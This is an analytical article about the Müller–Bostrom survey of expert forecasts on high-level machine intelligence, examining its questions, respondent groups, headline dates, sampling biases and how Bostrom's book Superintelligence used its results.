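# The Müller–Bostrom Survey of Expert Opinion on Human-Level Machine Intelligence

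## What the survey asked, and whom

The Müller–Bostrom survey is a poll of researchers, most of them computer scientists, about when machines will be able to do most human jobs and what will happen after that. Two philosophers at Oxford University, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, ran it in 2012 and 2013. In its best-known result, the median respondent gave even odds that such machines would exist by 2040.

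Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people worried that machines far more capable than humans might arrive within decades, while others ignored the subject or took it for science fiction. They wanted to know how specialists were divided. Their aim was to "gauge the perception", and they did not expect good forecasts, noting that predictions about AI have a poor record and tend to name a date about 25 years away, whenever they are made. Bostrom was also writing a book on superintelligence, and the invitation told respondents that the results would go into it.

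### Earlier polls

Researchers had answered similar questions before. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, who estimated how long it would take for a computing system to show adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, who headed Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, had already tried the questionnaire on colleagues at a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, according to Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. The scale ran from five years to fifty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at fifty years, which is further off than in almost all the polls that followed. (Müller and Bostrom reprint Michie's data as percentages, but the column adds up to 62, so the numbers are probably head counts.)

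The next poll on their list came from AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 to mark fifty years since the field's founding workshop there. Participants voted with wireless devices, and 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller took part, and he and Bostrom later got the unpublished results from the organisers. The forecasting project AI Impacts reports in its *AI@50 Survey* that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have read the question as partly about consciousness.

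Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed a group much more favorable to the idea, participants at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who want to build general intelligence directly instead of solving narrow problems. The 21 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation. Two years after that conference, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms at a conference of Bostrom's own institute and got a median of 2050. They called their survey an informal poll of a self-selected group.

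These figures describe different events, including holding a conversation, simulating every aspect of the mind, and, on the 2011 form, replacing people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". The audiences differed just as much. Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample, and they kept their questions close to the older ones so that they could compare answers over time.

### Publication

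*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) is a three-page summary of the survey, published in the newsletter *AI Matters*. The full account followed in 2016 as a chapter in a Springer volume that Müller edited. Müller and Bostrom toned down the abstract for the chapter, replacing "an agreement among experts" with the respondents' median estimate. The later wording is better because a median exists however much people disagree.

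The chapter also appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. Readers who first find it there may think the survey is recent, but the respondents filled in the form in 2012 and 2013.

### The four groups

The authors approached four groups, 549 people by their count.

| Group | Members | When the request went out | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, October 2011 | November 2012 | 88 |
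| AGI | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, December 2012 | About ten days after the meeting | 111 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | About 250 |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 |

Müller and Bostrom openly describe the leanings of each group. The PT-AI group consisted mostly of theorists who did no technical work and often distrusted large claims about progress in AI. One of the keynote speakers in Thessaloniki was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised the field since the 1960s. About 15 of the 88 belonged to a workshop on philosophy and the web. The AGI group did mostly technical work, but its members believed the field should return to the goal of general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. For the TOP100 group,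 Müller and Bostrom took a Microsoft Academic Search ranking by citations over all years, removed researchers who had died, added names to bring the total back to 100, and looked up their addresses on the web. Such a ranking favours long careers, and the group was older and more senior than academics in general and included many Americans.

Two of the groups already knew of Müller and Bostrom. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford meetings and hosted the other, where they announced the poll in person. So 199 of the 549 invitations (36%) went to people who had attended events they had run. The authors assumed that most of the Greek researchers and most of the highly cited ones had never heard of them, and thought this affected the response rates, which ranged from 10% to 65%.

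Each person received an email with a unique link to a one-page form, followed by reminders after ten and twenty days. The Greek association was an exception because Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' individual addresses. They wrote to its mailing list instead, so they could not tell which members had answered. In the letter to the TOP100 group, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

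Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them only once but counted their answers in each of their groups, so the totals include some people more than once.

### The four questions

The form opened by defining a "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as "one that can carry out most human ...". Four substantive questions followed, then three about the respondent's expertise and discipline, and finally a box for comments.

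Question 1 asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI. Respondents could select any number of 17 options, including neural networks, large datasets, faster hardware, swarm intelligence and whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software). The last options were methods "currently completely unknown" and no method at all. The question had no conditions attached. It was mainly meant to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before they estimated when it would arrive, and Müller and Bostrom attached little weight to the particular options.

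Question 2 produced the famous date. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and then name the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". If *F*(*t*) is a person's probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, given no major disruption, the three answers are the years in which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A tick for "never" at 90% means only that the person's *F*(*t*) never reaches 0.9, so that person may still think HLMI possible.

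The survey's dates assume that science continues undisturbed, so quoting them as unconditional forecasts makes HLMI look somewhat nearer than the respondents thought it was. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance that a war or a collapse will stop the work before then. That respondent's overall probability of HLMI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

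For question 3, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (The chapter has "every human" and the form reproduced in its appendix has "any human", which presumably means the same.) This is the survey's definition of superintelligence, and it is a lower bar than the one in Bostrom's book, where a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

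Question 4 made the same assumption and asked how good or bad the overall impact of HLMI on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, which the form described as "existential catastrophe". Although the question was about HLMI, Müller and Bostrom report the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence" and conclude that experts think superintelligence may well be bad for humanity. A respondent who expected HLMI but no superintelligence would have been rating only the impact of HLMI.

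Several respondents objected to the assumptions, and Müller and Bostrom published their remarks online in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke thought most of the form made sense only to people who believe HLMI is possible. Ziemke said question 1 lacked an option for those who merely doubt it, and found it odd that questions 3 and 4 made "non-believers" assume it would exist. People can make conditional forecasts about things they don't expect, just as they can say what they would do in a house fire, but someone who finds the very idea of HLMI confused has no sensible number to give, and any number they enter is still averaged with the rest. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that question 4 treats humanity as if it had a single interest and does not say what the outcome should be compared with.

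### What counts as HLMI

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by what a machine can do because they could find no agreed account of intelligence, or of how to measure it on one scale. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it is vague and puts people off. They also wanted a term without a history, since words such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp and might have annoyed everyone outside it.

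Müller and Bostrom only partly succeeded in keeping the wording neutral. The letter to the TOP100 group named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so its readers had a fair idea of the authors' interests before they reached the neutral definition. The abbreviation HLMI was not new either, since Sandberg and Bostrom had used it for "human-level machine intelligence" in the 2011 poll. The older phrase soon returned in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which follows Bostrom's book and uses "human-level machine intelligence" for what respondents had to date.

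The definition has several loose parts, beginning with "most". Müller and Bostrom concede that they should perhaps have said what they meant by it, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. The two can differ greatly, because a few occupations, such as selling, driving and cleaning, employ enormous numbers of people, while hundreds of others employ very few. The count also depends on how finely one divides professions. One anonymous respondent pointed out that "scientist" may be a single profession or several hundred, with "nuclear fission researcher" as one of them. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer did not know what "most human professions" meant. Pfeifer wrote that new professions keep appearing, and that work as a whole will have changed by the time anything like HLMI exists. The questionnaire does not specify whether a machine has to master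 the jobs of 2012 or those of its own day.

The phrase "typical human" is also unclear. One expert wrote back that they could not tell what a typical human was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded that person to answer anyway. Read literally, the phrase sets a very low bar, since the typical human cannot fly an airliner or remove an appendix. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession. Sutton objected that the questions seem to assume people work without aids. If professionals use software that keeps improving, the standard a machine has to meet rises too.

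The definition also left unclear whether one system must do everything. Mark Bishop, a critic of strong claims for AI who also had doubts about the sample, explained the problem most fully. Someone might expect machines to match people in several separate, tightly specified professions by a certain year, and still deny that any machine could handle most professions at once. Bishop did not think that a collection of specialised systems amounts to a general one, and said that this forced the answer "never" to question 2 and zero to question 3. Other respondents on the PT-AI page drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same wording. One thought that a bundle of narrow programs, with something like IBM's quiz-playing system Watson for medical and legal work, might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Another suspected that if purpose-built systems count, the target might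 already have been reached. The phrase "one that can" suggests a single system but does not rule out a bundle under one name. Two people with the same view of the technology could therefore read the question with reasonable care and still give answers as different as "never" and "already".

Respondents also differed over whether the definition included physical work. Caspar Bowden, a privacy campaigner, asked whether it presupposes android robots, since a machine without a body could be a run-of-the-mill accountant or lawyer but not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras, an engineering researcher, supposed that manual tasks were included and that progress would therefore depend on engineering as well. The 2011 poll had avoided the problem by asking only about cognitive tasks. The word "professions" in the later survey seems to include physical jobs, and on that reading HLMI also requires advances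 in robotics.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the survey's definition more precise by adding numbers. The machine must handle 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists. It must do each at least as well as the median-skilled person who is paid to do that job, after no more than six months of training, and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. This settles what "most" and "typical" mean, and it brings in physical work, since the list includes many manual occupations. The cost limit is very generous. An hour's work that a person does for $30 could cost $300,000 from the machine, so such a machine would put hardly anyone out of a job. Muehlhauser adds that other numbers give definitions with other implications. A forecaster who cares about employment might ask instead about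 70% of occupations at human cost, while one who worries about losing control of AI might look only at a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, at any price.

The choice of threshold also affects question 3. Machines improve unevenly, and Muehlhauser expects that by the time one reaches human level in the last occupation on a strict list, it will be far beyond human level in many of the others. Under that strict reading, HLMI comes late and superintelligence may follow almost at once. If a bare majority of professions is enough, HLMI comes sooner and the gap is longer. The form never defined the threshold, so a respondent's interpretation of it affects both the date they give for HLMI and the odds they give for superintelligence within two or thirty years afterward.

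## What the experts answered, and how the headline figures were made

Müller and Bostrom received 170 completed questionnaires. They took the median of the years that people named in question 2, first for each group and then for all the answers combined.

| Group | Answers | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
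| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four, pooled | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People usually quote the bottom row. Its three dates are separate medians, so they may come from three different respondents, and possibly nobody gave all three.

The chapter's abstract puts the 50% date "around 2040-2050". This is the range of the four group medians, from 2040 for the AGI group to 2050 for the Greek and the highly cited researchers. It is not a margin of error, and individual answers differed by far more than ten years.

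AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and its page on this poll both mistakenly list the pooled figures, 2022, 2040 and 2075, for the TOP100 group. The error makes the most eminent group look ten years more optimistic at the 50% mark than it was.

### Medians and means

The pooled mean for the 50% date is 2081, four decades later than the median. Müller and Bostrom explain that, with a range of 2012 to 5000, extreme answers could only be late. A few such answers raise the mean a lot. If one of the 163 dated answers changed from 2040 to 5000, the mean would rise by 2960 / 163, or about 18 years, and the median would hardly move.

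The gap between the median and the mean grows with the probability. It is 14 years for the 10% date (median 2022, mean 2036), 41 years for the 50% date, and 108 years for the 90% date (median 2075, mean 2183). In the Greek group, the 90% dates have a median of 2093 and a mean of 2292. That group had only 26 people, so a single answer of 5000 would add more than a century to its mean.

The standard deviation of the pooled 50% dates is 153 years, so a range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean starts in 1928. For answers this lopsided, the median better summarizes what a typical respondent thought, but a reader who sees only "2040" can't tell that some respondents expected to wait centuries.

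### The weight of the AGI group

The AGI group made up only 20% of the people invited but gave 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. Its median for the 50% date, 2040, was the earliest of any group. Pooling counts every answer equally, so the largest group has the most influence, and the pooled median is also 2040.

Giving the four groups equal weight produces a later date, with their medians averaging (2048 + 2040 + 2050 + 2050) / 4 = 2047. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives 2048. An average of medians is a crude measure, but both results suggest that the AGI group's high turnout made the headline date seven or eight years earlier. It made little difference at the other two probabilities, where equal weights give 2022 and 2077.

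Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also note the AGI group's share and its short timelines. They add that Müller and Bostrom used only descriptive statistics, so the chapter contains no test of whether the groups' dates differ by more than chance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran such a test on their own 2018 survey. People at a meeting on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference, gave earlier dates than people at two mainstream AI conferences, and the difference was statistically significant.

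AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect members of the AGI group to lean early: people who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. But the group's members also work on the problem most directly, so they may know more about it. The survey can't be used to separate bias from knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the group deserves less weight. In any case, seven years is a small correction when the pooled 10% and 90% dates are 53 years apart.

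### Respondents who answered "never"

Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both the means and the medians. They had to leave them out of the means because "never" is not a number. But they could have included them in the medians, because a median only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" comes after every year on the form.

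The omission matters most at 90%. If everyone else named a year, taking out 28 people leaves 142 dated answers, and 2075 is their median. The median of all 170 answers lies between the 85th and the 86th, about 60% of the way through the dated answers. It is therefore later than 2075, unless many people named exactly that year. How much later is hard to establish. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data online, but the results page at PT-AI now has only a reference to the chapter. At 50%, the same correction moves the median only to the 52nd or 53rd percentile of the dated answers, so 2040 would probably change little.

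The popular blog Wait But Why said in 2015 that over half of the experts were almost certain to see human-level AI by 2075. In the published figures, about 71 of the 170 respondents (42%) gave it a 90% chance by then. Bostrom also thought the pooled figure was too confident. He wrote in his book that a 10% probability of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, "seems too low", in a passage quoted by a participant in the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

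Gruetzemacher and colleagues handled the problem the same way as Müller and Bostrom. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed their survey gave at least one date so remote that it amounted to "never", and the researchers excluded those dates from the numerical analysis.

The Müller–Bostrom sample may have included more sceptics than the few who ticked "never". In question 1, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date. Unless they left that question blank, more than 20 of the 30 gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, despite having indicated that nothing would contribute to it. Some may only have wanted to register doubt and, as Ziemke complained, found no milder option on the list.

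### From HLMI to superintelligence

Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that superintelligence would follow within two years of HLMI, and 75% within thirty years. The means were 19% and 62%.

| Group | Within 30 years of HLMI | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 60% | 10% |
| AGI | 90% | 15% |
| EETN | 55% | 5% |
| TOP100 | 50% | 5% |
| All four, pooled | 75% | 10% |

The AGI group's weight matters more here than it did for the dates. The pooled 75% is well above the median of each of the other three groups, and the simple average of the four medians is 64%. The abstract reads "Experts expect that systems will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years", but the median highly cited researcher gave this only a 50% chance. Opinions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on the thirty-year question.

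The survey did not ask for a date for superintelligence, so some readers have calculated one. Wait But Why guessed that the median respondent would have put the gap between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence at 20 years, and added this to 2040 to get 2060 as the middle of expert opinion. Using the survey's own 30-year interval instead gives 2070.

Neither sum produces a median date. The pooled answers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and give superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. If the length of the gap does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance that both happen is

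0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375,

or 37.5% by 2070. With the TOP100 group's figures, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, by 2080.

These are minimum figures, because superintelligence could also arrive by 2070 if HLMI came later, for example in 2050, and the gap was short. The survey has no data on gaps between two and thirty years, so we can only guess how much this adds. If we draw straight lines between the published pooled points and ignore gaps longer than thirty years, the total is about 41% by 2060 and 51% by 2070. So 2060 is probably too early. The 2070 date may be close to the real median, but only by luck, since respondents gave a 75% chance, not 50%, that superintelligence would follow HLMI within thirty years.

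Even this calculation treats the pooled medians as one person's beliefs. The AGI group gave both the earliest dates and the highest odds of a quick transition, which suggests that the two answers were correlated. Someone who expected HLMI by 2040 may well have put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI at 90%, while someone who expected HLMI much later may have put it at 40%. The right way to estimate a date for superintelligence is to combine each respondent's own answers, which requires the raw data.

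### Good or bad for humanity

For the long-run impact of HLMI, Müller and Bostrom report means, which have the advantage of adding up to 100% apart from rounding. (Bostrom's book uses rescaled medians.)

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
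| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All four, pooled | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The two bad outcomes together get 31%, which the abstract gives as "one in three". The figure is 21% for the TOP100 group and 19% for the Greek group, against 35% for PT-AI and 36% for AGI. Most of the difference comes from the last column, existential catastrophe, which the AGI group gave three times the probability that the highly cited TOP100 researchers did. The AGI group also supplied the most answers again.

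Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). But "theoretical" doesn't fit the AGI group, which did mostly technical work. The first two groups may have differed from the others because their members had chosen to attend conferences on general intelligence or the philosophy of AI, where people discuss such outcomes. This can't be tested with the survey data.

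A mean also doesn't show how many people were worried. The TOP100 group's mean of 8% for catastrophe could come from 29 people who all answered about 8%, or from two who were certain of catastrophe and 27 who gave it 1%.

Wait But Why noted that these percentages are about HLMI, not superintelligence, and guessed that the figure for a neutral outcome would have been lower if the question had been about superintelligence. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability would have been divided between good and bad outcomes.

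### Which research would get there

In question 1, respondents ticked between four and five research approaches on average. The most common choice was cognitive science, with 47.9% of respondents. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine modules for abilities such as memory and planning in one system, and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) followed. About a third of respondents (32.5%) expected a contribution from methods that were still unknown. Logic-based systems, which had dominated the field's early decades, got 21.3%.

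The progress since then has come mainly from neural networks trained on very large datasets with enormous computing power. All three were options on the form and ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, but about 60% of respondents left neural networks unticked. The list of options may partly explain this. One anonymous respondent on the PT-AI comments page thought it should have had a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks.

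Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approach people favoured and when they expected HLMI. The groups did not differ significantly in the approaches they chose, except that 46% of the AGI group and 0% of the TOP100 group chose whole brain emulation.

On that point the highly cited researchers have been right so far. Brain emulation has made progress, but it has not produced today's AI systems and remains far from copying a human brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers have mapped all the connections in the brains of several adult fruit flies and built whole-brain models that reproduce some known circuit activity. They have not yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work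 directly on emulation.

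## Who answered, and how the book Superintelligence used the results

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take the survey, and 170 of them (31%) completed it. The survey's dates and percentages come from those 170 responses.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
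| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom had told the TOP100 researchers that the questionnaire would reflect the field's actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No group came close. Of the 379 people who did not respond, 224 were in the Greek group, perhaps partly because their request went to a mailing list, which is easier to ignore than a personal email. Without the Greek group, the response rate is 48%.

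A low response rate can cause non-response bias, which occurs when people who decline to answer hold different views from those who answer. Selection bias occurs when the people invited do not represent the population being studied. If all 111 members of the AGI group had replied, the group would have had no non-response bias, but it would still have consisted of people who chose to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence. The TOP100 list is a much better sample of leading researchers, but 71 of the 100 people on it did not reply.

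### Did the survey invite too many believers?

One respondent, Mark Bishop, wrote on the survey form that he suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the invitations had gone to a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI. His comment is on the PT-AI page. Bishop also commented on drafts of the chapter.

Most respondents did have a technical background. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline, 20 gave philosophy, and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average. But this only partly answers Bishop, because the AGI group, which gave the earliest dates, also did mostly technical work.

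*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) argues that only 29 of the 170 respondents, those from the TOP100 list, were leading experts, and that the largest group came from a specialised area whose researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Walsh suspected that other experts would be more cautious, and Walsh's 2017 survey did produce later dates. The count of 29 is a little harsh, since it treats a place on one citation ranking as the only proof of expertise.

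Walsh also points out that the AGI group was the keenest to respond. Its members may have been enthusiastic, but they had also heard Müller and Bostrom announce the poll in person about ten days earlier. The PT-AI participants got their request more than a year after their conference. The difference in turnout is therefore poor evidence of a difference in enthusiasm.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was blunter on the blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, writing that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". He was comparing it with a newer and larger survey of mainstream researchers, whose lead author, he disclosed, was his girlfriend. He counted both the PT-AI conference and the AGI meetings among the "wackier" parts of the sample. If the worry is about optimism, the criticism fits the AGI group much better than the PT-AI group. It seems wrong for PT-AI because that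 group included many sceptics and its median 50% date was only two years before that of the TOP100 group.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimated how much difference this kind of selection could make by comparing public predictions made since 2000 by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' predictions resembled the more optimistic half of the other researchers' predictions. From this rough comparison, it concluded that choosing an optimistic community probably moves the median by a few decades at most. The ten-year gap between the AGI and TOP100 medians in the Müller–Bostrom survey is well within that limit.

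### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, an AI critic who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. He called it a waste of time and said any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. The questionnaire contained no claim that superintelligence was imminent, and respondents could answer "never". But if other sceptics refused for the same reason, their absence made the survey's dates earlier. Müller and Bostrom took this worry seriously and printed the refusal, with permission, as a characteristic response.

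Some people with similar views did reply. One anonymous respondent wrote that AI would "go nowhere worthy" until the field dealt with Dreyfus's objections, and about 30 people ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Others may not have replied for reasons unrelated to scepticism. Some of the PT-AI non-respondents, for example, had come for the workshop on philosophy and the web.

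The response rates alone leave room for a large error. Fewer than half of the people in each of the PT-AI, EETN and TOP100 groups replied. Their answers put no limit on the median of the whole group, because the non-respondents might all have given later dates than everyone who answered. In the AGI group, which had the best turnout, 72 of 111 people replied. The median of the full group would be the 56th date in order, which is the 56th of the 72 known dates if all 39 missing dates were later than those, and the 17th if they were all earlier. The true median could therefore in principle lie anywhere in roughly the middle half of the answers. Such extreme cases are unlikely, but only information about the non-respondents can rule them out.

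Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to fill in the form, explaining that this would help to reveal any bias. They left out the AGI group, which had supplied 42% of their answers, because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction". They left out the Greek group because they could not tell which of its members had replied, and because it seemed very similar to the TOP100 group.

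Three non-respondents answered when pressed, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. The chapter reports only how far their dates were from their group's mean and median, but most of the dates can be calculated from those differences. The two TOP100 researchers gave, on average, 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. Their group's medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070, so these two expected HLMI much sooner than the people who had answered without being pressed.

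The PT-AI participant was much less optimistic, with a 10% date of 2031, eight years after the group's median. The chapter places this person's 50% date both 9 years before the group's mean and 55 years after its median, but these figures contradict each other, giving years two decades apart. On either figure, the date is at least 35 years later than the group's median.

Müller and Bostrom conclude that they "found no support for the worry" that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but admit that the sample is too small for a confident judgment. They note that the PT-AI reply was earlier than the group's mean, but this is weak reassurance because a few extremely late answers had pulled that mean more than forty years past the median. Compared with the median, the single PT-AI reply supports the worry, while the two TOP100 replies count against it.

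The two replies are only weak evidence against the idea that the silent TOP100 researchers were more sceptical. If the silent researchers had the same views as those who answered, two picked at random would both give dates earlier than the median 25% of the time. If 70% of them expected HLMI later than the median, this would still happen 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The two were also not really a random pair, since 15 of the 17 people approached in that group still gave no answer. Someone who thinks, like Dreyfus, that the exercise is misguided will probably ignore a personal email as well. The check could therefore reach people who had been busy or forgetful, but it was badly suited to finding the committed sceptics it was meant to find.

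Müller and Bostrom could also have checked for bias by comparing those who answered the first email with those who answered only after one or two reminders, on the assumption that slow respondents are more like non-respondents. This comparison would have used dozens of forms instead of three, but the chapter does not include it.

### Relying on the TOP100 group alone

One response to these problems is to use only one of the four groups, the TOP100. Muehlhauser criticizes most surveys on the subject because their participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were included by some accident such as attending a particular conference. In Muehlhauser's view, only the TOP100 part of the Müller–Bostrom survey avoids all three faults.

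TOP100 is a good choice as far as selection bias goes. A citation ranking may favour older researchers, but nobody gets onto it by being interested in superintelligence. Members of the Greek association arguably weren't selected for that interest either, though the association represents one country and had the lowest response rate. Muehlhauser's choice can't fix non-response, however. It replaces 170 answers from a doubtful mixture of people with 29 from a well-defined list of people, most of whom didn't respond. Muehlhauser saw this too, and suggested repeating the survey every three to five years with a serious effort to raise the response rate, and perhaps with the 300 most cited authors instead of 100. He was also cautious about what the existing answers showed. He wrote in his review that we know "Very little" about the timing of HLMI, and his own 70% confidence interval ran from about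 10 to 120 years.

Popular accounts often left out how few people had answered the survey. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) introduces the results as "a recent survey of the world's top-cited living AI scientists" and reports that AI scientists strongly expect HLMI this century. That description is accurate for the people on the list, but only 29 of them had answered.

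### The survey in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) uses the survey in a short discussion of expert opinion at the end of its first chapter. One table gives the median dates for all four groups and the combined sample. The book shows only the TOP100 group and the combined sample in a second table, on the step from HLMI to superintelligence, and in a bar chart on the long-run impact of HLMI. It therefore doesn't show that the AGI group gave the highest probabilities of a quick step to superintelligence and of catastrophe. An endnote gives the response rate of every group.

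The bar chart shows the median answer for each of the five outcomes, rescaled so that the five add up to 100%, whereas the chapter by Müller and Bostrom reports means. A few very worried respondents can raise the mean well above the median. If three respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. Bostrom warns in an endnote that the means are "significantly different", giving 7.6% in the TOP100 group and 17.2% overall for an extremely bad outcome.

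The chapter gives these two means as 8% and 18%. The 8% matches the book's figure after rounding, but the 18% does not. The book's figure is probably right, since weighting the four group means by number of respondents gives (43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170, or 17.0%.

Bostrom tells readers to take the dates "with some grains of salt", since the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, but adds that the dates agree with other surveys. His endnote cites the poll at the 2009 AGI conference and his own 2011 poll with Sandberg. These polls are weak support because they drew on the same sort of audience as the AGI group. His discussion omits the 2006 Dartmouth poll, where 82% of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do so. That is a higher bar than HLMI, which may justify the omission, but the surveys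 agreed less than the book suggests.

Bostrom also compares the results with interviews of about two dozen researchers by the blogger Alexander Kruel. One of them, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. He took HLMI to mean AI that could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. Bostrom considers Nilsson's dates fairly representative, but stresses that some other experts were confident HLMI would arrive by 2040 and others that it would never come.

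Bostrom disagrees with the median respondent on all three of the survey's main subjects. He thinks the dates leave too little probability for a late arrival, even after 2100. He expects superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than the respondents did, and he considers both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely than they did. The book's most distinctive claims go further than the survey's results, so they can't be based on it. Bostrom draws only what he calls a "weak conclusion" from the survey: HLMI has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, it could arrive much earlier or later, and the subject deserves a closer look.

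The preface is consistent with this modest use. Bostrom writes there that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near or that anyone can date it precisely, and most of the book deals with what would happen after machines reach human level. The chapter by Müller and Bostrom relies more on the answers. They conclude that experts expect superintelligence within a few decades and think it may well be bad, and that this "should be reason enough" to study its impact. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that they know of no compelling reason why progress should stop or why superintelligent systems should be good for humanity.

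### The dispute of 2016

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Some AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, disliked the attention it drew to the dangers of their work. In *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, he complained that the book relied mainly on surveys of opinion for its data on when human-level AI would arrive, and presented a poll of his own.

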